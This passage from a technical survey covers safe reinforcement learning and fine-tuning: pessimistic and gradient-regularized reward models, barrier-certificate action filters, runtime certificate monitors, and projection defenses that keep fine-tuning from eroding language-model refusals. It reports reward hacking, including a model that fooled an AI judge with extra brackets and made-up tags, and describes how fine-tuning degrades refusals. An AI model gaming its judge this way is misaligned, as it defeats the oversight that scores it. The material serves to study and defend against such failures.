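$V_r(\pi)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ under reward model $r$, and $\mathcal L(r)$ measures how badly $r$ predicts the human choices. The reward model has to lower the score of whatever policy exploits it while still fitting the data. Training two networks against each other is often unstable, so Xu and colleagues use best-of-$n$ sampling, which needs no training, as the policy.

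They tested the method on a 1-billion-parameter model that summarized online posts. A larger language model judged how often each policy's summaries beat human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

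Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward failed badly, while training on the pessimistic reward produced a good policy 114 nats from the reference. A large divergence is therefore not harmful in itself. However, the pessimistic reward beat the ordinary reward with a penalty by only 0.6 points. The gap was wider on a task of continuing film reviews in a positive tone, at 98.3 against 91.8.

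Xu and colleagues also prove that their solution performs nearly as well as any best-of-$n$ policy that the data cover. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward and that all rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$. The guarantee contains a factor of $(1+e^R)^2$, which is about 22,000 for $R=5$. Even with the most favorable values for the other terms, it would take about 5.6 million comparisons at that $R$ to get a useful guarantee with 95 percent confidence.

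Dropping the KL penalty also weakens safety, because at a divergence of 114 nats there is effectively no limit on how likely rare harms can become. Preventing them then depends on the reward model having learned to score them low.

### Gradient regularization and reference resets

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes steering training toward policies for which the proxy reward is likely to be accurate, however far they are from the reference policy. If similar responses have similar true rewards, a proxy that changes sharply between them must be wrong about at least one. Policies at sharp peaks of the proxy are therefore suspect. The method favors flat regions by subtracting a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the objective.

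Periodically resetting the reference policy has a similar effect if each stage runs long enough. In a run with a 1-billion-parameter model, the gradient spiked after each reset and then shrank, and the reward model's error on the policy's own responses shrank with it. Resets raised that model's win rate against the reference summaries from 62.2 to 78.1 percent. They raised the win rate of two of the three other models by 8 to 16 points and made almost no difference to the third.

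The table gives results for the explicit gradient penalty without a KL term. The first two rows show win rates on general instructions, and the rest show accuracy on grade-school math problems.

| Task and source of reward | Model size | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
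| Mathematics, language model as judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, language model as judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics, fixed rules | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, fixed rules | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

In the most striking failure, the 1.5B model's accuracy fell from 37.5 percent to 1.9 percent when it was trained on a judge's scores without regularization. In the same setting, the smaller model learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and made-up formatting tags. Both penalties prevented such a collapse in the larger model, and the gradient penalty left it more accurate.

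The supporting theory is further from practice than the results are. It assumes a policy that picks actions from a normal distribution, whereas a language model picks tokens, and it needs a measure of similarity between responses under which the true reward changes smoothly. The theory also covers only sharp errors, but a reward can be both wrong and flat, like Laidlaw and colleagues' pandemic proxy, which never included political damage. According to the paper, the gradient penalty could even encourage reward hacking in such a case, though the experiments showed no instance of this.

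### Comparing the new policy with the reference

All the methods so far try to prevent damage from errors in a fixed set of judgments. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) instead collect new judgments about the trained policy's behavior. They train a policy on the proxy reward, ask whether its behavior or the reference policy's is better, use the answers to learn a correction to the reward, and train again with the corrected reward. When the proxy has ranked two runs wrongly, they favor lowering the worse run's reward over raising the better run's, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too high.

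On the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato-watering tasks, repairing the reward beat the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties, including penalties on state visitation. The repaired rewards produced policies better than the reference policy on all four tasks. A weak reference policy seriously handicaps a penalty, but this method only needs the reference policy to provide a useful contrast, so it still worked when that policy acted at random.

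The judgments came from the simulators' true rewards, so they were far more reliable than human judgments would be on such long, complicated runs. Someone also has to run the flawed policy to collect its behavior, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real patient. Over-optimization can return after the repair. On the glucose task, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

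## Barrier certificates and action filters

Trust regions and KL penalties limit how far training moves a policy. To keep aircraft and robots out of dangerous states, control engineers often use a safeguard that does not depend on that distance. They find a set of safe states that the system can always stay inside, then put a filter between the policy and the machine to change any action that would leave the set. Unlike a limit on expected total cost, this constraint applies at every moment, and it applies to any policy behind the filter. The proof that the system stays in the set relies on a function called a barrier certificate. In practice, finding and checking that function involves several approximations, and their errors again grow as the system moves away from familiar behavior.

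### How a barrier certificate proves safety

Suppose that a fixed policy takes the system from state $s$ to state $f(s)$ in one step. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, set three conditions for a function $h$ to certify that the policy is safe:

- $h(s)\ge0$ in the starting state.
- $h(s)<0$ in every unsafe state.
- If $h(s)\ge0$, then $h(f(s))\ge0$.

The first condition ensures that the system starts in the set where $h$ is non-negative, and the second ensures that this set contains no unsafe states. The third ensures that each step from inside the set ends inside it, so the system never leaves the set and never reaches an unsafe state. This argument covers infinitely many steps without requiring anyone to simulate more than one.

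Finding $h$ is hard because some safe states lead to an unsafe state whatever the agent does. Luo and Ma call these states irrecoverable. A car traveling at 30 meters per second, 20 meters from a wall, has not crashed, but if its brakes can slow it by at most 8 meters per second each second, it needs 56 meters to stop. Distance to the wall is therefore not a valid certificate for this car. Distance minus stopping distance, $h=x-v^2/16$, is valid if the policy brakes fully whenever $h$ reaches zero, because $h$ stays constant under full braking.

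This kind of certificate covers a single policy, since $f$ includes the policy's choices. After a training update, someone has to prove the third condition again. A control barrier function avoids this by requiring only that in every state of the set, at least one available action keeps the system inside. The usual version also limits how fast the system may approach the edge:

$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\kappa)\,h(s_t)\qquad\text{or, in continuous time,}\qquad\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h,$$

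with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 and $\alpha$ positive. Each step may use up at most a fraction $\kappa$ of the remaining margin, so $h$ can shrink toward zero but cannot become negative.

### Changing an action as little as possible

Given a control barrier function and an action $a_{\text{prop}}$ that the policy proposes, the filter solves

$$\text{minimize } \|a-a_{\text{prop}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to the barrier condition}.$$

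The filter leaves a proposed action unchanged if it meets the condition and otherwise substitutes the nearest action that does. Suppose a robot controls its speed directly, $h$ is its distance $x$ to a wall in meters, and $\alpha$ is 10 per second. The condition then limits its approach speed to $10x$ meters per second. At a distance of 2 meters, the filter allows a proposed speed of 5 but reduces one of 25 to 20. If the filter acts continuously, the distance can shrink no faster than $e^{-10t}$, so the robot never touches the wall.

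In many mechanical systems, the action affects $dh/dt$ linearly. Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning* that in this case the filter only has to solve a quadratic program, which computers can do fast enough while the machine is running.

A valid control barrier function is a global proof of safety, covering every state in the set and all later times. A policy that training has changed completely is therefore as safe behind the filter as the original. Real filters fall short of this proof. They check the barrier condition only at intervals, some treat the effect of an action as linear when it isn't, and many rely on a certificate or system model learned from the states that an earlier policy visited.

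### Checking the condition at intervals

A digital controller measures the state, picks an action and holds it until the next measurement. Suppose the robot's filter does this every 0.2 seconds. At 1 meter from the wall it permits a speed of 10 meters per second, which meets the condition exactly. Before the next check, the robot travels 2 meters and ends up 1 meter past the wall. In general, one step takes it from $x$ to

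$$x-0.2\times10x=-x.$$

If the wall were only a line on the floor, the condition would then require the robot to return at 10 meters per second, and the robot would jump back and forth across the line forever, even though the condition held at every check. This happens because the robot's speed stays fixed for the whole interval, when the speed limit should fall continuously as the robot approaches the line.

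*Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues, 2022) tests the predicted state at the next check instead of the current rate of change. It also limits the permitted decrease in one interval to the current value of $h$. For an interval $\Delta t$ and the linear rule in the example, this means $\alpha\,\Delta t\le1$. The robot breaks this requirement, since $10\times0.2=2$. It could comply by checking every 0.1 seconds or by lowering $\alpha$ to 5, which limits its speed to $5x$.

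The prediction brings in another error. Computing exactly where the system will be at the next check usually means solving differential equations that have no closed solution, so the controller uses a numerical approximation. Let $e$ be the largest distance between the predicted and the true next state, and let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant of $h$, meaning that $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then

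$$h(\text{true next state})\ \ge\ h(\text{predicted next state})-Le.$$

A filter that requires the predicted value to be at least $Le$ therefore keeps the true value non-negative at the next check. For example, suppose a vehicle can accelerate at up to 5 meters per second squared, and the model assumes its speed stays constant between checks. With checks every 0.2 seconds, the position error is at most $\tfrac12\times5\times0.2^2=0.1$ meters. If $h$ is a distance, so that $L=1$, the required margin is also 0.1 meters. With checks every 0.02 seconds, it falls to 0.001 meters.

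Taylor and colleagues use the same product of Lipschitz constant and model error, but they don't add it to the condition as a margin. They prove that the system still stays in a set slightly larger than the safe one, and that checking often enough makes the excess as small as desired. An engineer who wants to prevent even small violations can draw the boundary a little short of the real hazard. In simulations of single and double pendulums balancing upright, the worst excursion from the safe set shrank once the interval between checks was short enough.

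Their guarantee covers only the moments of measurement. Between two checks, the system could cross the boundary and return. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, close this gap for a certificate that they train on recorded trajectories. They tighten the limit on the certificate's rate of change by

$$\bar t\,M_f\,(M_hL_f+M_fL_h).$$

Here $\bar t$ is the longest gap between samples, $M_f$ is the state's highest possible speed, and $M_h$ is the certificate's steepest slope. $L_f$ and $L_h$ are Lipschitz constants for the system's velocity and the certificate's slope. During a gap, the state can move by at most $\bar tM_f$, and the expression in brackets bounds how much the certificate's rate of change can vary per unit of movement.

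Such margins can be very cautious because they multiply worst cases that may never occur together. Taylor and colleagues object that earlier margins often contained exponentials of Lipschitz constants and so required extremely high sampling rates, which can set off vibrations that the model omits. They also think that when sampling is frequent, crossing the safety boundary between samples often doesn't matter. That is reasonable for a limit on a pendulum's angle, but less so if the boundary is a wall or a person.

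### Treating the effect of an action as linear

In 2018 Gal Dalal and colleagues proposed a safety layer, a last stage in the policy network that corrects each action. A learned network $g(s)$ predicts how the action will change a measured safety signal $c$ by the next step:

$$c(s_{t+1})\approx c(s_t)+g(s_t)^{\top}a_t.$$

If the prediction exceeds the limit $\ell$, the layer makes the smallest correction that brings it back:

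$$a^*=a-\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{c(s)+g(s)^{\top}a-\ell}{\|g(s)\|^2}\Big)\,g(s).$$

This takes almost no computing time, and the network can represent a complicated dependence on the state. But within each state, the prediction is linear in the action. Suppose a motor heats up by half a degree times the square of the current in amps. A straight line fitted to currents between 0 and 2 amps has a slope of about 0.75 degrees per amp. With the motor at 70 degrees and a limit of 80, the layer permits up to 13.3 amps, because it predicts a rise of 10 degrees. The true rise is 89 degrees. This error would not show up under an early policy that used small currents, but it would cause overheating once a later policy learned to draw more.

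A continuous-time control barrier function often avoids this fault because in many machines the instantaneous effect of an action is linear, though its effect over a whole interval usually isn't. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels, 2025) points out that a barrier condition on the next sampled state is generally not linear in the action. A filter that keeps the quadratic program for speed therefore has to reserve a margin for the curvature or check often enough to make the curvature negligible.

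The safety layer is also local in time, so it cannot detect an irrecoverable state unless the safety signal already reflects the danger. An example of such a signal is the distance to an obstacle minus the stopping distance.

### Errors in a learned model

People rarely know the equations of a complicated machine, so they fit a model to data. The fit is best in states that the data contain, which are the states that earlier policies visited. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, calculate how much a model error weakens a certificate. They study certificates built on a compressed version of a system, with fewer variables than the original. If the compressed model misjudges the rate at which the state changes by at most $\epsilon$, the barrier condition for the real system becomes

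$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h-L\epsilon.$$

The value of $h$ can now fall below zero, but not below $-L\epsilon/\alpha$, where the two terms on the right-hand side cancel. The system is still safe if every state with $h\ge-L\epsilon/\alpha$ is safe.

With $\alpha=10$ and a speed error of at most 0.5 meters per second, the robot near the wall needs 5 centimeters of clearance for model error. If checks run every 0.2 seconds, $\alpha$ must be lowered to 5, which doubles this clearance to 10 centimeters.

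The guarantee depends on the largest error anywhere in the region, but people usually measure the error where they have data. Suppose the recordings come from a dry floor, and a new policy takes a shortcut across a wet one, where the robot moves toward the wall up to 3 meters per second faster than the model predicts. The robot then needs 30 centimeters of clearance. A filter with 5 centimeters in reserve would approve an action that leads to a collision, for the same reason that the surrogate cost was wrong about the warehouse robot's dangerous aisle.

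Compression can also merge a safe state with an unsafe one. Lutkus and colleagues therefore treat a compressed state as unsafe if any unsafe state maps to it. This preserves the guarantee but can rule out many safe states.

### Training the certificate, model and policy together

Luo and Ma try to extend the certificate as fast as the policy changes. Their method, Co-trained Barrier Certificate for Safe RL (CRABS), starts with a policy that is safe but earns little reward, then repeats four steps.

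1. Collect data. In each state, the agent considers 100 slightly randomized actions and takes one that should keep it in the certified set. If there is none, it follows the certified policy instead.
2. Retrain the model, which consists of five neural networks that each predict the next state.
3. Retrain the certificate for the current policy, with a penalty for giving up states that the previous certificate covered.
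4. Improve the policy's reward while keeping it within the certificate.

The certificate $h$ is a neural network whose formula makes it positive in the starting state and negative in every unsafe state, whatever the network's weights. This satisfies two of the three conditions, so only the third needs training. The method maintains 10,000 candidate states and repeatedly moves them toward places where the policy might leave the certified set, judged by the worst of the five predictions. It then adjusts the certificate to remove the failures it finds.

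The certificate requires all five networks' predictions to stay inside the set, so it is more conservative where data are scarce and the networks disagree. As new data bring the predictions together, the set can grow. The model therefore has to be accurate only slightly beyond the states already visited, which makes the method, in effect, a trust region over states instead of policies.

Luo and Ma designed four simulated tasks, three of which earn the most reward near the edge of safety.

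| Task | What earns reward | Safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | Keeping a pole vertical | The pole stays within 1.5 radians (86 degrees) of vertical |
| Tilt | Holding the pole near the largest angle at which the motor can balance it | Same |
| Move | Moving a cart far from the center while it balances a pole | The pole stays within 0.2 radians (11 degrees), the cart within 0.9 of the center |
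| Swing | Swinging the cart's pole through large angles | The pole stays within 1.5 radians, the cart within 0.9 |

In four runs per task, CRABS had no violations during training. The four comparison methods, including CPO, all had many, with at least 80 unsafe episodes even on the simplest pendulum task and up to several hundred on other tasks. Those methods cannot reach zero violations because they learn what is unsafe by experiencing it, whereas CRABS can use its model to predict a fall without having fallen. CRABS earned reasonable rewards on all four tasks, but Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard method whose only safeguard was a penalty for violations, earned more on Move and Swing.

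The count of zero violations starts only once there is a safe initial policy. Luo and Ma obtained that policy by running SAC for 100,000 steps and picking the first intermediate version that was safe. Since SAC often violated the limits in their tests, this preparation probably involved violations too. The comparison with CPO is also less reliable than it looks, because they cut CPO's batches from 50,000 steps to between 1,000 and 5,000 to make it learn from less data, and smaller batches make its cost estimates noisier.

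Luo and Ma claim no formal guarantee. The search for failures can miss some, and five networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way. The tasks have only two or four state variables, and a run on Swing took about 60 hours, including 33 spent learning certificates. Luo and Ma found it harder to learn an accurate enough model of larger systems, even for states like those in the data. Still, learning the certificate clearly helped, since the method had many violations and earned little reward when they used a hand-designed one instead.

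### Searching for counterexamples

A certificate that holds at every sampled state may fail at states between the samples. Shakhesi and colleagues address this by alternating between a trainer and a verifier. The trainer fits a candidate function to a finite set of states. The verifier then searches the entire region for counterexamples, which are states where the condition fails, and adds any it finds to the training set. The process ends when the verifier proves that the region contains no counterexamples.

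To cover infinitely many states, the verifier divides the region into boxes. In each box, it finds the best action for the state at the center and computes a lower bound on how well that action works throughout the box. The verifier approves the box if the bound shows that the condition holds everywhere in it, or if the box lies entirely outside the certified set. Otherwise it splits the box and tries again. If a box becomes very small without approval, the verifier reports its center as a possible counterexample, so it can reject a valid function, though it never approves an invalid one.

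The method also allows for disturbances, such as gusts of wind, that push the next state by at most $w_{\max}$. The margin has the same form as the one for model error:

$$h(f(s,a))-(1-\kappa)\,h(s)\ \ge\ L\,w_{\max}.$$

The first test used a system with two state variables and disturbances of up to 0.04, and the loop took about 8 minutes on a laptop. The resulting function's steepest slope inside the certified set is about 2.7, so the margin is 0.11, a tenth of the function's highest value.

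The second test, a cart balancing a pole, has four state variables and took about 12 minutes. That time is a poor guide to larger problems because only two of the variables mattered. The safety limit concerned only the pole's angle and its rate of change, and in the model neither depends on the cart's position or speed. Shakhesi and colleagues report that verification time grows exponentially with the number of states.

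They also chose a quadratic polynomial for the certificate instead of a neural network, to keep the filter fast. They used their neural network policy only to train the certificate. They left it out of the verification because a policy that works in every state would need far more samples, and its complexity could slow the verifier.

The number of samples needed to prove a certificate by dense sampling also grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for two variables, but $10^{24}$ for the twelve that describe a drone's position, orientation and motion. Rickard and colleagues compared their neural certificates with an earlier sampling method on a two-variable model of a jet engine, where the earlier method needed about 257,000 samples and 85 minutes. They calculate that it would need at least $10^{19}$ samples for a system with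 four variables.

Their own method needed 1,000 recorded trajectories and about 6 minutes for the jet engine, but it gives a weaker guarantee. With 99 percent confidence, the certificate's conditions fail on at most about 1.5 percent of new trajectories. For the four-variable system, with 100 trajectories, that limit was about 21 percent, which is too high for most safety purposes. The guarantee also assumes that new trajectories start from the same distribution as the recorded ones and follow the same dynamics. A policy update changes the dynamics, so the old percentage no longer applies.

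### Monitoring a certificate in use

Even if no one can verify a certificate in advance, a monitor can look for evidence against it while the system runs. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu et al., 2026) describes how to do this for systems with random disturbances. Its certificate $B$ uses the opposite sign convention from $h$, so high values mean danger. $B$ must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not increase in expected value from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most $B$'s value in the starting state. For example, if $B=0.05$ at the start, the risk is at most 5 percent.

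The monitor treats the last condition as a game in which it bets that $B$ will rise. It starts with a score of 1, and at each step it multiplies the score by

$$1+\lambda\,(B_{t+1}-B_t),$$

where it chooses the stake $\lambda$ before seeing the next value. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can make the expected score grow. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the score ever reaches 20 to one in 20. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent per episode, however often the monitor checks.

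The simplest strategy stakes $1/B_t$ each time, which makes the score equal to $B_t/B_0$. The alarm then sounds only when $B$ has risen twentyfold, for example from 0.1 to 2, which is well above the minimum for unsafe states. Cao and colleagues' adaptive strategy bets nothing while recent changes in $B$ add up to a decrease, and otherwise bases the stake on the recent trend. The score can therefore grow over repeated rises even if $B$ falls back between them.

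They tested both strategies from 1,000 starting states with 1,000 runs each. The table gives the results for the constant alarm threshold of 20.

| Certificate | Strategy | Highest alarm rate for any starting state | Starting states with an alarm rate above 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, first system | Simple | 4.8% | 0% |
| Valid, first system | Adaptive | 0.9% | 0% |
| Valid, second system | Either | 0% | 0% |
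| Invalid after a new disturbance | Simple | 100% | 18.1% |
| Invalid after a new disturbance | Adaptive | 92.0% | 82.1% |
| Invalid from the start | Simple | 69.4% | 24.0% |
| Invalid from the start | Adaptive | 96.3% | 79.0% |

The false-alarm guarantee held, and the adaptive strategy detected the invalid certificates from far more starting states. An alarm means that the certificate is wrong, but the system may still be safe. The system with the new disturbance set off many alarms but never became unsafe, while the system whose certificate was wrong from the start became unsafe in 42.9 percent of runs. Stopping at the alarm, with a threshold that demands stronger evidence early on, reduced this to 22.7 percent, preventing fewer than half of the unsafe runs.

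Cao and colleagues also monitored a simulated robot arm controlled by a large pretrained model that turns images and instructions into movements. They introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without a safeguard, and in 19 with an alarm that locked its brakes. Sometimes the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated to trigger the alarm.

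These runs used a threshold that starts low to catch problems early, which weakens the false-alarm guarantee. The nominal false-alarm rate was 10 percent, but the theorem allows up to about 27 percent at this setting. No fault-free run set off an alarm. With a constant threshold, which guarantees a rate of at most 10 percent, 40 of the 180 faulty runs left the workspace.

The theorem limits false alarms but not missed alarms, so the absence of an alarm does not prove that a certificate is valid. The limit applies to each episode, so at 5 percent, a system with a valid certificate could produce as many as 50 false alarms in 1,000 episodes. The monitor also does not detect crossings between samples, a problem Cao and colleagues leave to future work.

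### Filters that block too much

Caution reduces performance, and a safe filter can be so restrictive that it is nearly useless. In Shakhesi and colleagues' two-variable test, the published formula describes an ellipse covering about 35 percent of the safe area. The filter rules out the rest, some of which may be irrecoverable. A simple polynomial can fit the true set of recoverable states poorly, and every margin for disturbances or model error shrinks the certified set further.

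Blocking too many actions also slows learning. If a filter keeps replacing the agent's actions with those of a cautious policy, the data contain mostly cautious behavior, and the model never becomes accurate enough to certify anything else. CRABS counters this by exploring close to the certified policy. It also gives blocked actions a very low value during training, so the policy learns to stop proposing them.

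A filter that uses an uncertain model may reject every action, even though a valid control barrier function by definition has an admissible action in every state of the set. Suppose the filter has to raise $dh/dt$ by 2 units and, under the model, each unit of braking adds 1 ± 0.5. In the worst case, each unit adds 0.5, so 4 units of braking are enough if the brakes can deliver them. If the uncertainty is ± 1.2 instead, each unit might subtract 0.2. Braking harder then makes the worst case worse, and so does accelerating, so no action passes.

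Lederer and colleagues prevent this by requiring the estimated effect of an action to be large enough compared with its uncertainty. Their controller tracks the ratio of effect to uncertainty while it runs. When the ratio gets too low, the controller applies stronger actions in a direction known to be safe, measures the result and updates the model. They prove that, with high probability, an admissible action then always exists. The proof assumes that the direction of an action's effect is known and that its strength never falls below a positive minimum. Steering and braking systems normally meet that assumption, but systems whose controls can reverse or fail do not.

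A filter without such a guarantee needs a fallback for when no action passes. CRABS returns to its certified policy, and Cao and colleagues' robot arm locks its brakes. Locking the brakes works for an arm above a table, but an aircraft cannot stop in midair and a balanced pole falls over when its motor stops. Such systems need a fallback that is proven safe from every state in which the filter might use it.

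## Fine-tuning that avoids safety-relevant weight directions

Companies and researchers often fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it further on examples of a new job. This can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if every example is harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary instructions. The share of harmful requests it answered unsafely rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent.

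A KL penalty limits how far fine-tuning shifts the model's outputs, while a newer family of defenses constrains changes to the weights. These methods look for the few directions in weight space, or combinations of weight changes, on which refusals depend. They then keep the fine-tuning updates at right angles to those directions. The defense is local because it measures the directions at one setting of the weights, and the directions can change as training moves the weights away from that setting.

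### Finding the sensitive directions

The usual tool is the Fisher information matrix. Take a set of harmful requests $x$ with safe responses $y$, and average over them the product of each response's gradient with itself:

$$F=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)^{\top}\big].$$

If the weights change by a small amount $\Delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new models' responses to these requests is about $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$. CPO uses its matrix $H$ in the same way for the states that its current policy visits.

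The eigenvectors of $F$ are orthogonal, and each eigenvalue gives the curvature of the KL divergence along its eigenvector. $F$ has low rank, in the loose sense used here, if a few eigenvalues make up most of the total. Small weight changes then disturb refusals strongly along those few directions and hardly at all along the rest.

Several groups have found safety concentrated in a few weight directions. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, report that about 8 eigenvectors per layer accounted for 90 percent of the eigenvalue sum. Guo, Chen and colleagues compared refusals with science questions, using the 64 largest eigenvalues in each part of the network. The largest accounted for 49 percent of the sum of those 64 for refusals and 27 percent for science questions. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the gradient from one safety example lies in nearly the same few directions as the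 gradient from a whole batch.

Fine-tuning updates are far from random, so the defenses deliberately remove their overlap with the sensitive directions. If the updates were random, the low rank of the sensitive subspace would make accidental damage unlikely. On average, a random direction in a space of $n$ dimensions has only a fraction $d/n$ of its squared length within any given set of $d$ dimensions. With 10 sensitive directions among 3 billion weights, that is one part in 300 million, so a random update would have to be about 17,000 times as long as one entirely within the sensitive directions to do the same damage.

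### Removing the overlap

Let the columns of $V$ be the protected directions, each of length 1. The basic operation subtracts from the fine-tuning gradient $g$ its component along them:

$$\tilde g=g-VV^{\top}g.$$

Most of these methods use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which reduces the number of trained parameters by freezing each large weight matrix and training two thin matrices whose product is added to it.

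SafeAnchor computes $F$ for the LoRA weights from 500 safety examples, selects the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues make up 90 percent of the total, and removes the components along them from every gradient. It is meant for models that learn several subjects in turn, so after each subject it recomputes these directions and merges them with the old ones. It also penalizes changes in the model's responses to the safety examples, and retrains briefly on those examples if refusals fall by more than 5 percent.

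Guo, Wu and Yiu trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then programming. Their safety score averages refusals, truthfulness and freedom from bias.

| Version | Safety score | Score on the new subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Strict projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Relaxed projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Full SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |
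| Full SafeAnchor without recomputing the directions | 80.1 | 61.0 |

Projection clearly accounts for most of the benefit. The relaxed version leaves in some of the overlap in layers that matter less for safety, so it should protect safety slightly less well than strict projection. But it scored 2.8 points higher, which the theory behind the method does not explain.

GuardSpace, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, protects what the layers compute on harmful prompts. Let the columns of $X$ be the inputs that a layer receives while the model reads a set of such prompts. GuardSpace builds a projection matrix $P$ with $PX=0$ and places it after the LoRA matrices $B$ and $A$, so that

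$$(W'+BAP)X=W'X,$$

where $W'$ is the frozen part of the layer. However much $B$ and $A$ change, the layer's output on those prompts stays the same. The next layer then receives the same input as before, and so on through the network.

For the recorded prompts, this protection is therefore exact for updates of any size, unlike a Fisher approximation. But it does not cover inputs outside the recorded set, which can come from a new harmful prompt or from the model's own partial response.

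Zhang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on grade-school mathematics with 10 percent harmful examples mixed in. Ordinary LoRA raised the share of unsafe responses to unfamiliar harmful prompts from 2.4 to 56.0 percent. With GuardSpace, the share was 3.6 percent, and mathematics accuracy was 28.0 percent, compared with 23.8 percent for LoRA. GuardSpace without its projection gave 52.0 percent unsafe responses. As expected, the projection worked better when it covered more prompts. A projection built from 120 prompts left 24.8 percent of responses unsafe, while one built from more than 220 left 4 to 6 percent.

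Two other methods vary the projection. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) remove only the gradient components that conflict with safety, and report a theoretical bound on safety drift. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a projection matrix once, on the original model, and applies it to every weight update. It also constrains the network's activations.

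### How fine-tuning can curve into the sensitive directions

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that starting at right angles to the sensitive directions gives false reassurance. Their theory follows gradient descent with very small steps, where the training time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Let $g$ now be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights $\theta_0$, and let $P$ now be the projection onto the sensitive directions. The theory has three conditions:

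1. **Low rank.** The $d$ largest eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\lambda$, and the rest add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The first gradient has almost no component along the sensitive directions: $\|Pg\|\le\varepsilon$.
3. **Curvature coupling.** As training follows the gradient, the gradient turns toward the sensitive directions: $\|F^{1/2}P\,(\nabla g)\,g\|\ge\gamma$.

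The matrix $\nabla g$ contains the second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, so $(\nabla g)\,g$ measures how the gradient changes along its own path. Expanding the path to second order gives

$$\theta(t)-\theta_0=-t\,g+\tfrac12t^2(\nabla g)\,g+O(t^3).$$

The first term has almost no sensitive component, but by the third condition the second term does. Movement along the sensitive directions, weighted by their curvature, is therefore at least

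$$\tfrac12\gamma t^2-\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\varepsilon t-O(t^3),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $F$. This is the quadratic drift.

Springer and colleagues define safety loss as the fall in the average log-probability of the ideal safe responses. Near the starting weights, it is about half the square of the weighted movement, or $\gamma^2t^4/8$ if $\varepsilon$ is negligible. In that case, doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by 16. They use this fourth-power growth to explain why a model can seem stable for several steps and then fail quickly.

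The fourth-power law holds only when the initial overlap $\varepsilon$ is very small. Otherwise, the linear term can dominate at first, making safety loss grow with the square of time during that period.

### A two-variable example

Suppose a model has only two weights, $x$ and $y$, both starting at 0. The fine-tuning loss is $-x-cxy$ and the safety loss is $\tfrac12\lambda y^2$, so only $y$ affects safety. Training follows

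$$\frac{dx}{dt}=1+cy,\qquad\frac{dy}{dt}=cx.$$

At the start, $dy/dt$ is zero, and a check of the first gradient finds no overlap with the sensitive direction. But $x$ soon grows to about $t$, which makes $y$ grow at a rate of $ct$. So

$$y\approx\frac{ct^2}{2},\qquad\text{safety loss}\approx\frac{\lambda c^2t^4}{8}.$$

With $\lambda=100$ and $c=0.1$, the coupling is $\gamma=c\sqrt\lambda=1$, and the safety loss is 0.125 at $t=1$ and 2.0 at $t=2$. Both values match $\gamma^2t^4/8$. Springer and colleagues state the law with an extra factor of $\lambda$, but $\gamma$ already includes the curvature $\lambda$, and their proof ends with $\gamma^2t^4$.

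A single check at the start fails in this example, but projecting the gradient at every step works. If training removes the $y$ component of each gradient, $y$ stays at zero and so does the safety loss. The fine-tuning loss at $t=2$ is only slightly higher, at −2.00 instead of −2.05.

Springer and colleagues cite GuardSpace as an example of projection that protects only a snapshot. That criticism fits a one-time check better than GuardSpace, which applies its projection throughout training. Curvature in the fine-tuning loss cannot push the weights in a direction that every step excludes. The projection fails only if the sensitive directions change or if the method missed some at the start.

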